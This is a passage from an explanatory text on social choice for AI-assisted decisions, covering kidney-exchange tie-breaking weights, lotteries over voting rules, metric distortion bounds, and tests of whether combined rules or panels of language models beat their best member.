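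Simulations compared the system with one that breaks ties arbitrarily, running five years of daily matching 20 times for each. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs, but the new system matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, so the way ties were broken had a large effect on who was matched.

Almost all of that effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both systems. Patients who already had the worst chances and also had an unpopular profile lost the most. The survey participants compared individual patients and were never asked whether this was fair.

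When the researchers replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1.000 down to 0.993, the matches changed very little. Most ties are probably between two patients, where only the order of the weights matters. The result is reassuring, because a weight of 1.000 against 0.236 does not mean that one life is worth four times as much as another.

Freedman and colleagues describe the design as a hybrid of applying a general moral theory and imitating examples. Applying a theory requires designers to choose a disputed one, while a system that only imitates examples cannot explain its decisions and may learn people's prejudices. The public chose which patient characteristics to include, so the software's decisions could be explained in terms that people had accepted, and the software never received a patient's race. The researchers acknowledge that more subtle bias could remain.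 They also advise against using their weights in a real exchange, since the participants were neither medical experts nor representative of the public, and a real system would need more than two ages.

The selection of characteristics is also open to doubt. The survey counted the characteristics that respondents thought of themselves, and it gave age as an example. Freedman and colleagues note that only 9 people mentioned criminal record, but perhaps 30 would have accepted it as a factor if asked directly. In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether dependants mattered when they had to give their reasons. A short discussion before the survey might therefore have produced a different list.

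People's choices between patients also change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average in controversial cases, and almost never in uncontroversial ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people, with more changes on harder questions. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers made more errors, and the errors increased over time.

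This is a stronger objection to modelling individuals than to the tie-breaking order. If people changed their answers at random and equally often on every question, all the percentages in the table would move towards 50% but stay in the same order. The smallest gap between neighbouring types is about seven percentage points, so the order could probably stay the same even if people changed their answers somewhat more often on some questions than on others. A real change of opinion would alter it. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics over time, and a single survey cannot show whether their earlier or later answers deserve more trust. An exchange that used public weights would need to repeat the survey regularly and ask some questions more than once.

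Participants would still disagree with each other even if their answers were perfectly stable. The fixed weights always rank a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks above one who drinks heavily, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) therefore replaced the fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, and drew a new set for each pair that joined the exchange. Each set ranks the eight types of patient from 1 to 8. Under this method, the patients who received kidneys had a median average rank of 3.24 in the drawn rankings, compared with 3.66 under the fixed weights and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

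The comparison's design favours the new method, because it measures success by the same orders that the method uses to choose recipients. The comparison still shows that a system can reflect minority views without arranging fewer transplants. But a patient's chance of getting a kidney then depends partly on which weights the software happens to draw.

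## Combining rules by lottery

A designer can toss a coin to decide which of two rules to use, instead of applying them in sequence. Suppose the software faces one of two situations, and the votes don't show which one. Rule R gets all the possible welfare in the first situation and a third of it in the second, and rule S does the reverse.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|
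| Rule R | all | 1/3 | 3 |
| Rule S | 1/3 | all | 3 |
| Even lottery | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.5 |

The lottery halves the worst-case factor, or distortion, because R and S do badly in different situations. If both got a third in situation 2, any lottery between them would also get a third. The 1.5 is an average over the coin toss, so the system may still get only a third once the toss has picked R or S.

If the designer knows the votes and the utilities, a lottery never beats the better rule. With the utilities given earlier for the eleven votes, Copeland's winner *a* provides 6.6 and Borda's winner *b* provides 8.2, so a coin toss between the two rules yields 7.4 on average.

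When the designer knows only the rankings, a lottery can help even on a single profile. Suppose again that each voter's favourite is worth 1, the last choice 0 and the middle one anything in between. In the worst case for *a*, *a* provides a total value of 4 and *b* provides 9, so *a* falls short by a factor of 2.25. In the worst case for *b*, *b* provides 5 and *a* provides 8, a factor of 1.6. An even lottery between them averages 6.5 in both cases, so it falls short by a factor of at most 1.38. Lowering *a*'s chance from 50% to 40% reduces this factor to 1.29.

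Lotteries and staged combinations also preserve different formal properties. With a shortlist and a run-off, including one Condorcet rule was enough to elect *a*, but a coin toss between Copeland and Borda elects *a* only half the time. However, a lottery between two monotonic rules stays monotonic, in the sense that extra support never lowers an alternative's chance of winning.

A lottery over rules that resist lying also resists lying. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if no voter can ever gain from a false ranking, the rule must be a lottery over rules that either consult a single voter or have only two possible winners. One example is to draw two pantries at random and hold a majority vote between them. On the eleven votes, this elects *a* with probability 2/3 and *b* with probability 1/3.

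### Maximal lotteries

A lottery can also settle a majority cycle. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s, come from a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the alternatives. They draw one alternative from each lottery, and the player whose alternative a randomly chosen voter prefers wins. A player who chooses a maximal lottery wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, so it picks *a* on the eleven votes.

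Now take the cycle that one changed vote created earlier, in which *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5, *b* beats *c* by 9 to 2, and *c* beats *a* by 6 to 5. The margins are 1, 7 and 1. For the lottery to break even against each alternative, its probabilities must satisfy

- against *a*: *p*(*c*) − *p*(*b*) = 0
- against *b*: *p*(*a*) − 7*p*(*c*) = 0
- against *c*: 7*p*(*b*) − *p*(*a*) = 0

The solution is 7/9 for *a* and 1/9 each for *b* and *c*. *a* gets the highest probability because the only alternative that beats it, *c*, loses heavily to *b*. If all the margins are equal, as in the three-voter cycle, each alternative gets 1/3.

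Maximal lotteries need only head-to-head counts, so developers of language models can use them on pooled comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to maximal lotteries, just as the standard training method corresponds to Borda. It searches for a model whose responses win at least half of the comparisons against any other permitted version of the model. Gölz and colleagues found that this lottery method loses as little welfare as possible. Chance is less intrusive here than in most decisions, because language models usually draw their responses at random anyway.

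### Getting below a factor of three

When the aim is to keep the average distance between voters and the winner low, no rule without a lottery can guarantee a factor below 3. In the earlier example with two alternatives a mile apart and evenly divided voters, a coin toss lowers the average distance from 3/4 of a mile to half a mile, and the factor from 3 to 2. No lottery can do better on those votes, so no lottery rule can guarantee a factor below 2.

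For years nobody knew whether a lottery rule could guarantee a fixed distortion bound below 3 for any number of voters and alternatives. Random dictatorship guarantees 3 − 2/*n* with *n* voters, which is 2.82 for eleven voters but approaches 3 as *n* grows. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) explains why the problem was hard. A rule cannot achieve such a bound if it uses only first choices, as random dictatorship does, or only head-to-head counts, as maximal lotteries do. The paper also proves that maximal lotteries achieve 3.

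They got below 3 with a lottery between maximal lotteries and a new rule called RaDiUS, short for random dictatorship on the uncovered set. RaDiUS first removes weak alternatives, then draws a voter and picks that voter's favourite among the rest. It uses a threshold *t* between 1/2 and 1, and *x* removes *y* if

- at least a share *t* of voters prefer *x* to *y*, and
- any alternative that at least a share *t* prefer to *x* has a majority of that size over *y* too.

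This rule resembles the one Tarsney recommends for moral theories, but it sets a higher threshold for a win. On the eleven votes with *t* = 0.8, the rule removes *c* because 9 of the 11 voters prefer *b* to *c*. The draw then selects *a* with probability 6/11 and *b* with probability 5/11.

The combined rule uses a maximal lottery about 55% of the time. Otherwise it uses RaDiUS with a threshold drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.876, with higher values somewhat more likely. Charikar and colleagues proved that the combined rule's factor is at most 2.753.

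### Why the bad cases do not coincide

Maximal lotteries do badly when slightly under half the voters are at the same point as the best option, *o*, and the rest are just over halfway from *o* to another option, *x*. Then *x* is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery picks it, even though its total distance from the voters is nearly three times that of *o*. RaDiUS with a threshold of 0.8 removes neither option and picks *o* almost half the time, so its expected total distance is about twice that of *o*.

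RaDiUS does badly when voters' favourites are scattered. Suppose 80% of voters are one mile from *o*, from a compromise *k* and from a personal favourite, and three miles from one another's favourites. They rank their own favourite first, *k* second and *o* third. The other 20% live at *o*, two miles from everything else, and rank *k* last. With many favourites and a threshold of 0.8, *k* removes *o* but narrowly fails to remove the favourites. RaDiUS then picks somebody's favourite, whose total distance from voters is about 3.5 times that of *o*. The maximal lottery picks *k*, whose total distance is 1.5 times that of *o*.

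The general argument has three steps:

1. A maximal lottery has a factor near 3 only if nearly half the voters are almost at the best option, *o*.
2. If well over half the voters prefer some *k* to *o*, then someone in that cluster does. That person is almost at *o* and is at least as close to *k*, so *k* is almost at *o* too.
3. Any alternative with a big enough majority to remove *o* from the RaDiUS list is therefore nearly as good as *o*. With a threshold just above one half, the factor of RaDiUS then comes close to 2.

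Two works from August 2026 independently found a simpler rule to combine with maximal lotteries and lowered the factor to 2.5. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) calls this rule Integrated Veto. As in Plurality Veto, each alternative starts with a score equal to its share of first places. Each voter then lowers the score of the remaining alternative they like least, all at the same constant rate, until every score is zero. An alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its average score over the process. On the eleven votes, *c*'s score reaches zero first and *b*'s last, and the chances of winning are 38% for *a*, 56% for *b* and 6% for *c*.

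Frank's proof compares the two rules using a single number, *q*. In any group of alternatives that includes the best one, each member has some share of voters who rank an alternative outside the group above it, and *q* is the smallest of these shares. When *q* is near 0, almost everyone ranks one particular member above all the outsiders. The factor is at most 1 + 2*q* for Integrated Veto and at most the smaller of 3 and 1 + 1/*q* for a maximal lottery.

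| *q* | Integrated Veto | Maximal lottery | Even lottery between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A set of distances can involve several groups with different values of *q*, but the factor never exceeds the highest of the groups' bounds. An even lottery therefore guarantees a factor of at most 2.5.

Changing the weights cannot improve this combination, even if the weights depend on the votes. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) describes one set of distances for which the distortion of maximal lotteries approaches 3 and that of the veto rule approaches 2, and another for which the figures are reversed, so the two rules are in the same position as R and S.

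### One lottery instead of two rules

The best guarantees now come from a single lottery rule, the stable *k*-lottery. It modifies the game behind maximal lotteries so that one player draws *k* alternatives instead of one, and the rival wins only if a randomly chosen voter prefers the rival's alternative to all *k*. A stable *k*-lottery keeps the rival's chance of winning at or below 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 1 it is a maximal lottery, and as *k* grows it approaches random dictatorship, so intermediate values compromise between the two. Cai and colleagues proved that *k* = 2 guarantees a factor of 7/3 (about 2.33).

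For the eleven votes, always picking *a* is not stable when *k* = 2. Both draws would be *a*, and 5/11 of the voters would prefer *b*, which is above the limit of 1/3. The stable lottery picks *a* with probability 7/11 and *b* with probability 4/11.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 36% | 45% | 18% | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
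| Maximal lottery with RaDiUS | 79% | 19% | 2% | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery with Integrated Veto | 69% | 28% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 64% | 36% | 0% | 2.33 |

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) makes *k* random, with possible values of 1, 2, 9 and 10. Cai and colleagues replaced the number of draws with a more flexible function and reached 2.1248. No lottery rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so little improvement is possible. These results are very recent, and AI models did much of the mathematics. Shah obtained the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit that model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas in their analysis. Both papers use computer calculations to verify their final bounds.

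Mixing two rules was therefore a useful step towards a better rule, but a designer who wants a low worst-case distance no longer needs a mixture. However, all these factors are averages over the random draw, and a single draw can be much worse. Suppose 99 voters live at one pantry and one voter lives at another, a mile away. Random dictatorship has a factor of only 1.98 here, but one time in a hundred it picks the lone voter's pantry, which is on average 99 times as far from the voters as the other one. With these votes, a maximal lottery always picks the pantry where the 99 voters live.

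### When mixing brings no gain

A designer who doesn't know whether distances or utilities describe the voters better might toss a coin between a rule suited to each. The toss keeps at least half the welfare of the rule suited to utilities, so the factor for utilities at most doubles. There is no such guarantee for distances, because if one rule can lead to unlimited distance, using it half the time can too. For example, the Harmonic Rule, a lottery rule that is nearly optimal for utilities, has no limit on its factor for distances, and neither does a coin toss between it and random dictatorship.

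*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) instead modifies the Harmonic Rule. The modified rule has a constant factor for distances and a factor of roughly √*m* for utilities with *m* alternatives, which is close to the best any lottery rule can do. With 100 pantries, the utility factor is roughly 10, compared with 10,000 for the best rules without lotteries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

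These guarantees require complete rankings. If people rank only their top 10 of 1,000 alternatives, a rule that has a constant factor for distances has a factor of order 1,000 for utilities, while a rule designed only for utilities could achieve a factor of order 100. Virtual democracy avoids this problem because its models rank every alternative.

A combination of rules can have a guarantee no better than the average of its parts. *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (Babashah, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which several winners are chosen and voters and candidates lie on a line. Its rule guarantees a factor of 2.41 for committees of two and 2.33 for committees of three. For larger committees, the paper combines the two versions. The guarantee for a committee of five is 2.37, the weighted average, which is the result of assuming that both parts do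 their worst at once. The mixtures with maximal lotteries have better guarantees than either of their members only because the proofs show that both members cannot do their worst at once.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

A better guarantee doesn't by itself justify deciding by chance. The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries on other grounds in "Fairness" (1990). He argued that people can have claims to a good, meaning that it is owed to them, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery gives each an equal chance, which Broome treats as a partial substitute for the kidney.

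Broome's argument supports lotteries among people with claims, which differ from lotteries between voting rules. On the eleven votes, a coin toss between Borda and Copeland gives *a* and *b* equal chances and *c* none, even if the households that rely on *c* are just as hungry. Random dictatorship gives *c* a chance of 2/11, but only because two voters ranked it first. The argument justifies such chances only if the votes are good evidence of how strong the claims are. If the claims are equal, the software should hold a lottery among the recipients directly.

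The main objection to choosing a rule by lottery is that a grave decision should rest on reasons. A patient who asks why someone else got the kidney will not be satisfied to hear that the software picked Borda at random, especially if Copeland would have chosen her. The objection has little force when no reasons remain for preferring one option over another. Ties have to be broken somehow, and alphabetical order is as arbitrary as a coin toss but favours the same people every time. Charikar and colleagues point out that real elections often break ties by lot, and that choosing citizens by lot for public roles goes back to ancient Athens.

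The objection is much stronger when a lottery can override reasons. The mixture with RaDiUS gives the food to *c* in 2% of draws, although nine of the eleven voters prefer *b*. The designer can defend the mixture by citing its better guarantee over all possible votes and distances, but that guarantee has little to do with this donation. A lottery can also be worse for everyone than a compromise. In the earlier moral parliament, all four theories did better with the fourth pantry, *d*, than with a lottery among their favourites.

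In some decisions, each option can get a share instead of a chance of winning. Charikar and colleagues give the examples of dividing a budget between projects and of Rome's two consuls, who switched responsibilities every month. A charity whose rule gives recipient *a* a 64% chance could instead send it 64 of the next 100 similar donations, or use one of the proportional rules, which keep track of who has lost. A kidney or a car's split-second choice cannot be divided, so the case for a lottery there depends on whether the claims are equal.

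### Checking the draw

The software's operator could repeat the draw until a preferred option wins. An option with a 40% chance wins at least one of two draws 64% of the time, and at least one of five 92% of the time. An auditor can't detect this from a single result. Even if the operator raises a pantry's chance from 50% to 55% in every draw, an auditor needs about 800 draws for an 80% chance of detecting it. A busy food charity might make that many in a few weeks, but a kidney exchange could take years.

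The charity can prevent most of this by publishing a sealed record of the votes and the chances before each draw, and then taking the random number from a public source that it doesn't control. Anyone with access to the record can later repeat the calculation. The order matters because an operator who already knows the number can change the list of options to suit it.

A simpler lottery is also easier to check. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, found a rule that computes a list without chance and then draws one entry, with every entry equally likely. The list's length has a fixed limit however many voters or alternatives there are. The factor is still below 3, though the guaranteed improvement is small and unspecified. The charity could publish such a list and let a member of the public draw the winner.

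The designer must also decide how often to draw. As with random dictatorship, the results average out if the software draws anew for each decision, but not if one draw settles the whole year. Frequent draws can still produce long streaks. In 100 draws with equal odds between two pantries, a given pantry has nearly a one in three chance of losing at least seven in a row. Drawing in batches of four, with two wins for each pantry, limits a losing streak to four. But staff can then predict the last result in every batch, and a dispatcher who prefers one pantry could hold back a large donation until that pantry is certain to win.

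## Testing whether a combination beats its best member

A combination of rules is harder to explain than a single rule, so a designer needs a reason to expect better decisions from it. The proofs about combinations concern formal properties and worst cases. They don't show whether Borda + Copeland, with a run-off between the two winners, would send food to better places than Borda alone. To find out, the designer has to test the combination against its best member.

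A lottery between voting rules doesn't need this test if the standard scores each decision separately, because on average it can't do better than the best of those rules.

### A test in five steps

1. Fix the standard of success. The designer writes down what makes one decision better than another before seeing any results.
2. Collect cases like those the system will face, and keep each person's votes separate.
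3. Run every rule and every combination on the same votes, so that any difference comes from the rules. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the verdicts of nine simulated workers, reusing the same votes for each way of combining them.
4. Keep the cases on which the winners differ. If people have to judge the decisions, they need to see only these.
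5. Use some of these cases to choose the best single rule and the best combination, then compare the two on fresh cases.

The fourth step can leave very few cases to study. Copeland always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and so does Borda + Copeland, so they can differ only in cases without one. In the 2022 election data, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, so at most 14% could have shown a difference.

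The last step guards against mistaking luck for a real improvement. Seven rules make 21 pairs. Suppose all 21 combinations are exactly as good as the best single rule, and each disagrees with it in 50 cases. If their results were independent, there would be a 29% chance that at least one combination won 33 or more of its 50 cases. The real chance is lower because the combinations use the same votes, but a designer who reports only the best of the 21 results will still exaggerate its quality.

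### Fifty cases out of a thousand

Suppose Borda + Copeland and Borda pick different winners in 5% of 1,000 cases. Only those 50 cases can show which is better, because the two make the same decision in the other 950. If the combination makes the better decision in 30 of the 50, that is only weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good rules would split 50 cases at least that unevenly about 20% of the time, just as a fair coin would. The combination has to make the better decision in at least 33 cases to bring that probability below 5%.

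A combination that really is better in 60% of disputed cases needs about 200 of them for an 80% chance of passing such a test. If the rules disagree in 5% of cases, that takes roughly 4,000 cases. A charity with 100 donations a day could collect them in six weeks, but the 1,760 past donations in the Pittsburgh study would have supplied only about 88 disputed ones. The gain would also be small, because winning 60% of the disputed cases and losing 40% is a net improvement of one decision in every hundred.

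The cases may also be less varied than they look. If 20 of the 50 disputes are between the same two pantries, those 20 are closer to one observation than to 20 independent ones.

### What the jury theorem promises

The usual reason to expect a gain from combining rules is the jury theorem, which goes back to Condorcet's work of 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

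P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0, so a larger jury does more harm.

Now let three voting rules be the jurors. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78.4%. Eleven such rules would be right 92% of the time. But the result depends heavily on how the errors overlap:

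| When the three rules make their errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| Always on the same cases | 70% |
| Always exactly two at a time | 55% |

In the last row, the rules make 90 errors in total per 100 cases, enough for two errors in each of 45 cases. The majority is then wrong in those 45 cases, more often than any of its members.

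Voting rules are unlikely to err independently, because they all use the same votes, including any mistakes that the participants' models share. The selective verification work models this kind of problem as a shared failure, a hidden state in which all the workers' error rates change at once. For three rules that are each right 70% of the time, a shared failure makes the gain from combining them smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. If the votes lead all three to the wrong answer in 20% of cases and the rules otherwise err independently, the majority is right 76.6% of the time. If that share rises to 28%, the majority is right 71.8% of the time.

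Some of the overlap can be measured without knowing which decisions are correct. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) found that Borda and Copeland returned identical winners in 85.7% of 10,000 random elections. Two rules that were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree in at most 58%. The elections had one to five alternatives, so in about 40% of them the rules had little or no room to disagree. They still agreed in roughly three quarters of the rest.

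A majority vote among rules also depends on how many the designer takes from each family. On the eleven votes, four of the seven rules in the earlier table pick *a* and three pick *b*, so *a* wins. If the designer adds two more scoring rules, *b* wins by 5 to 4, although they add no new information. The run-off method avoids this problem because it ignores how many rules support each alternative.

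### Adding voters who share mistakes

Errors can overlap just as much when the voters are separate AI models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how questions on betting markets had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. The majority was right only 82.93% of the time, because the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

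More voters help only up to a point. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* voters who are right as

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* · (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters. With *ρ* = 0.6, three voters have the same variance as 1.4 independent ones, and an unlimited number have the same variance as only 1.7. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) worked out what such correlations do to accuracy. It took agents that are right 80% of the time and the range of correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. In its simplified model, even an infinitely large majority would still be wrong in 4% to 18% of cases, when independent agents would almost never be.

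A majority can also do worse than its best member when the members differ in quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote can't recover the correct answer when most of the voters choose the same wrong one. The test compares a combination with its best member because beating the average member is much easier.

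### Rules that neural networks learn

A designer can train a neural network to be the voting rule instead of combining known rules by hand. The network takes voters' rankings as input and returns a winner, and training adjusts it until its winners score well on the designer's chosen measure. A hand-made combination should at least match the network on that measure, or have some other advantage over it.

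In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) first trained neural networks to copy known voting rules, using artificial elections and networks that treat all voters alike by design. The best networks picked the same winner as plurality in 100% of test elections, Borda in 99%, Kemeny in 94%, Copeland in 83% and minimax in 80%. On real rankings of sushi, puzzles and films, agreement was at least 96% for every rule, probably because artificial elections contain more close contests.

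They then trained networks to find the alternative with the highest total utility. The networks saw only rankings, but the researchers had generated the utilities behind them and could check the answers. With every division of a voter's utility among the alternatives equally likely, the results were as follows:

| Rule | How often it picks the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Best network | 69% |
| Scoring rule designed for these utilities | 65% |
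| Borda | 56% |
| Copeland | 52% |
| Minimax | 50% |
| Plurality | 42% |

The network has not really beaten the designed scoring rule, because that rule aims for the highest average welfare rather than the most frequent success. The scoring rule is also very simple, giving each place in the ranking points equal to the average utility of the alternatives that voters put there. A charity that can ask a sample of people for ratings could calculate these points itself and explain the rule. Any combination of Borda and Copeland should therefore be tested against this rule as well as against Borda and Copeland individually. Anil and Bao did not examine their networks' worst cases, and they warn against relying on the networks until someone does.

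Learned rules can lose their lead when conditions change. In *Objective Social Choice*, Pitis and Zhang (2020) simulated voters estimating the true quality of ten alternatives from different amounts of evidence. The voting rule received the amount of evidence each voter had seen, but not the evidence itself. Pitis and Zhang measured regret, the quality of the best alternative minus the quality of the one chosen. The table shows the average regret with 30 voters.

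| Rule | Noisy evidence, as in training | More precise evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.663 | 0.0217 |
| Formula that weights voters by evidence | 0.606 | 0.0163 |
| Neural network | 0.594 | 0.0211 |

In the conditions it was trained for, the network's regret was 10% lower than Borda's. With more precise evidence, its advantage shrank to 3%, and the formula did much better than both. With only three voters and precise evidence, the network was slightly worse than Borda. New cases from the same source would not have revealed this weakness, so a designer should also test on cases from a different season or city.

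Pitis and Zhang's weighting suits what they call collective estimation, where voters try to discover a fact. They contrast it with collective compromise, where the voters' own interests define a good result. A driver who has made a thousand trips may know more about travel times than a new volunteer, but that doesn't mean the driver's moral views should count for more.

A model can be highly accurate and still be unfair. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three kinds of network to copy plurality, Borda and Copeland, then checked the networks against voting principles. One network copied plurality while losing only 4.6 percentage points of accuracy, but it broke neutrality in 19.5% of profiles, so a pantry could lose the food because it was listed third instead of first. The neutrality test was strict, since a profile failed if any of 50 random renamings of the alternatives changed the result.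 Two of the three kinds of network also violated anonymity, so their results could change with the order of the voters. Training on renamed copies of the same elections helped no more than training on an equal number of new elections.

One way to fix the neutrality problem is to run the network on every possible order of the alternatives and average the results. With five alternatives, this takes 120 runs. Hornischer and Terzopoulou used this method in another experiment, where they trained networks to satisfy the principles directly, without copying any rule. They measured how well the networks satisfied anonymity, neutrality, the Condorcet test, Pareto and independence.

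| Rule | Condorcet | Independence | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Black's rule | 100% | 35.2% | 87.1% |
| Nanson's rule | 100% | 40.0% | 88.0% |
| Best network | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

Both hand-made combinations have higher averages than Borda and Copeland, but the lead of Black's rule is not convincing. Every rule in the table fully satisfies the other three principles, so the averages differ only because of the two columns shown. Hornischer and Terzopoulou estimated each percentage from 400 profiles, so the margin of error is about five points for independence and one point for the average. Black's rule has the Condorcet advantage by design, so that advantage is certain. The equal weights in the average don't settle whether it is worth a possible loss of independence, which depends on how much the designer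 values each principle.

The best network's winners differed from those of any one known rule in at least 9% of elections, so learning can produce a new rule. A pantry can get the reason for a decision from Black's rule, but not yet from the network. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) instead trains a rule to promote welfare while a second network votes strategically against it.

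### Voting rules for panels of language models

Developers now often combine the answers that several copies of a language model, called agents, give to the same question. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 such systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes a wider range of methods, including a committee of judge models that assesses a debate and then takes a majority vote.

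Zhao and colleagues tested ten methods on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Ten copies of a model each ranked the possible answers, and the method picked one. With GPT-4, on the general knowledge test MMLU, following a randomly chosen copy gave 75.6% correct answers. Plurality gave 82.5%, and the other five ranking rules gave 81.9%. Voting therefore mattered far more than the choice of voting rule. Across eight models and three tests, the best and worst of the six ranking rules were never more than 2.3 points apart, and in 18 of the 24 comparisons the gap was below one point.

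Such small gaps are to be expected when the voters are copies of one model and mostly agree. The rules differed more below first place. Borda was better than plurality at keeping wrong answers out of the top three, which matters for software that shows a dispatcher a list. Zhao and colleagues did not test combinations of rules, but they note that developers could build them by connecting their modules in sequence.

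*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting methods with three consensus rules, which required different levels of agreement, using three agents that discussed each question first. Voting did much better than consensus on murder mysteries (55% correct against 28%) and on reading comprehension. The two were almost equal on a third reasoning test, and consensus did better on knowledge questions, by one to five points. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the counting method, because the voting groups discussed for 3.4 rounds on average and the consensus groups for 1.4.

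Approval voting, the favourite of Laslier's voting theorists, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer. A designer who wants models to cast approval ballots should first check whether they do this. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy improved by about 3% when each agent drafted an answer before seeing the others', which fits the jury theorem's emphasis on independence.

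Both experiments used models that are now long outdated, and both relied on questions with answer keys. MMLU includes questions about morality, but these also have fixed answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that group decisions often have no right answer and suggest a benchmark that measures how well a decision represents the group's preferences.

Takeshita and colleagues, in the work described earlier, came closest to a moral test. They found that a vote among three models trained on different moral theories matched common-sense judgements more often than any of the three did alone. That result supports combining the theories, but it doesn't show whether combining voting rules helps, and the standard was popular opinion. None of the experiments described here compares a combination of voting rules with its best member on moral cases, so a designer can't infer from better scores on murder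 mysteries that a combination will make fairer decisions about food.

### Success without an answer key

A moral test has no answer key, so the designer has to choose another standard for judging decisions. If people disagree only because they make errors in judging a shared truth, the better decision is the one closer to that truth. But Halpern and colleagues point out that people's values may really differ, and then choosing the standard is itself a moral decision.

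The eleven votes show how much depends on it. The utilities are those used earlier to measure lost welfare.

| Standard | *a* | *b* | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer it to the other | 6 | 5 | *a* |
| Total utility | 6.6 | 8.2 | *b* |
| Voters who get their last choice | 3 | 2 | *b* |

Borda + Copeland picks *a* and Borda picks *b*, so the combination wins by the first standard and loses by the other two.

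One option is to have pantry staff, drivers and recipients judge which decision was better for each disputed donation. They would see the facts about both pantries but not which rule chose which. These people know things the models leave out, such as whether a pantry's freezer works. However, their verdicts are another set of votes, which the designer has to combine. If the people who voted also serve as judges and a majority settles each case, a Condorcet rule by definition can't lose wherever a Condorcet winner exists, so those cases can't test it. Asking different people helps only if their opinions don't split the same way, and asking for ratings instead brings back the problem of comparing one person's scores with another's.

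Reflective agreement requires more work from the judges. They compare their verdicts with their principles, revise whichever seems less secure, and discuss the result with others, much as the philosopher John Rawls recommended in his account of reflective equilibrium. The decision they still accept at the end counts as the better one. This filters out hasty answers, but Seth Baum's doubt that reflection reliably improves people's views applies here too, and a confident speaker may persuade the rest. Rules tend to disagree when people are closely divided, so the judges may reach no agreement on many of the disputed cases, which are the ones the test depends on. Dropping the unresolved cases would leave the designer with even fewer than 50.

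The charity can compare voting rules by their effects on welfare, such as how many people each donation fed, how much food spoiled and how far the driver went, without asking anyone for a verdict. In the Pittsburgh data, the voting system did better than the dispatchers on equality, poverty and distance, so nobody had to decide how much each one mattered. Two voting rules that use the same models will probably differ less, and one may do better on equality but worse on distance. The designer then has to decide how much each measure matters, which is the moral question the vote was supposed to answer. Welfare is still a useful standard when the charity can afford to measure it for a sample of donations but not for all of them.

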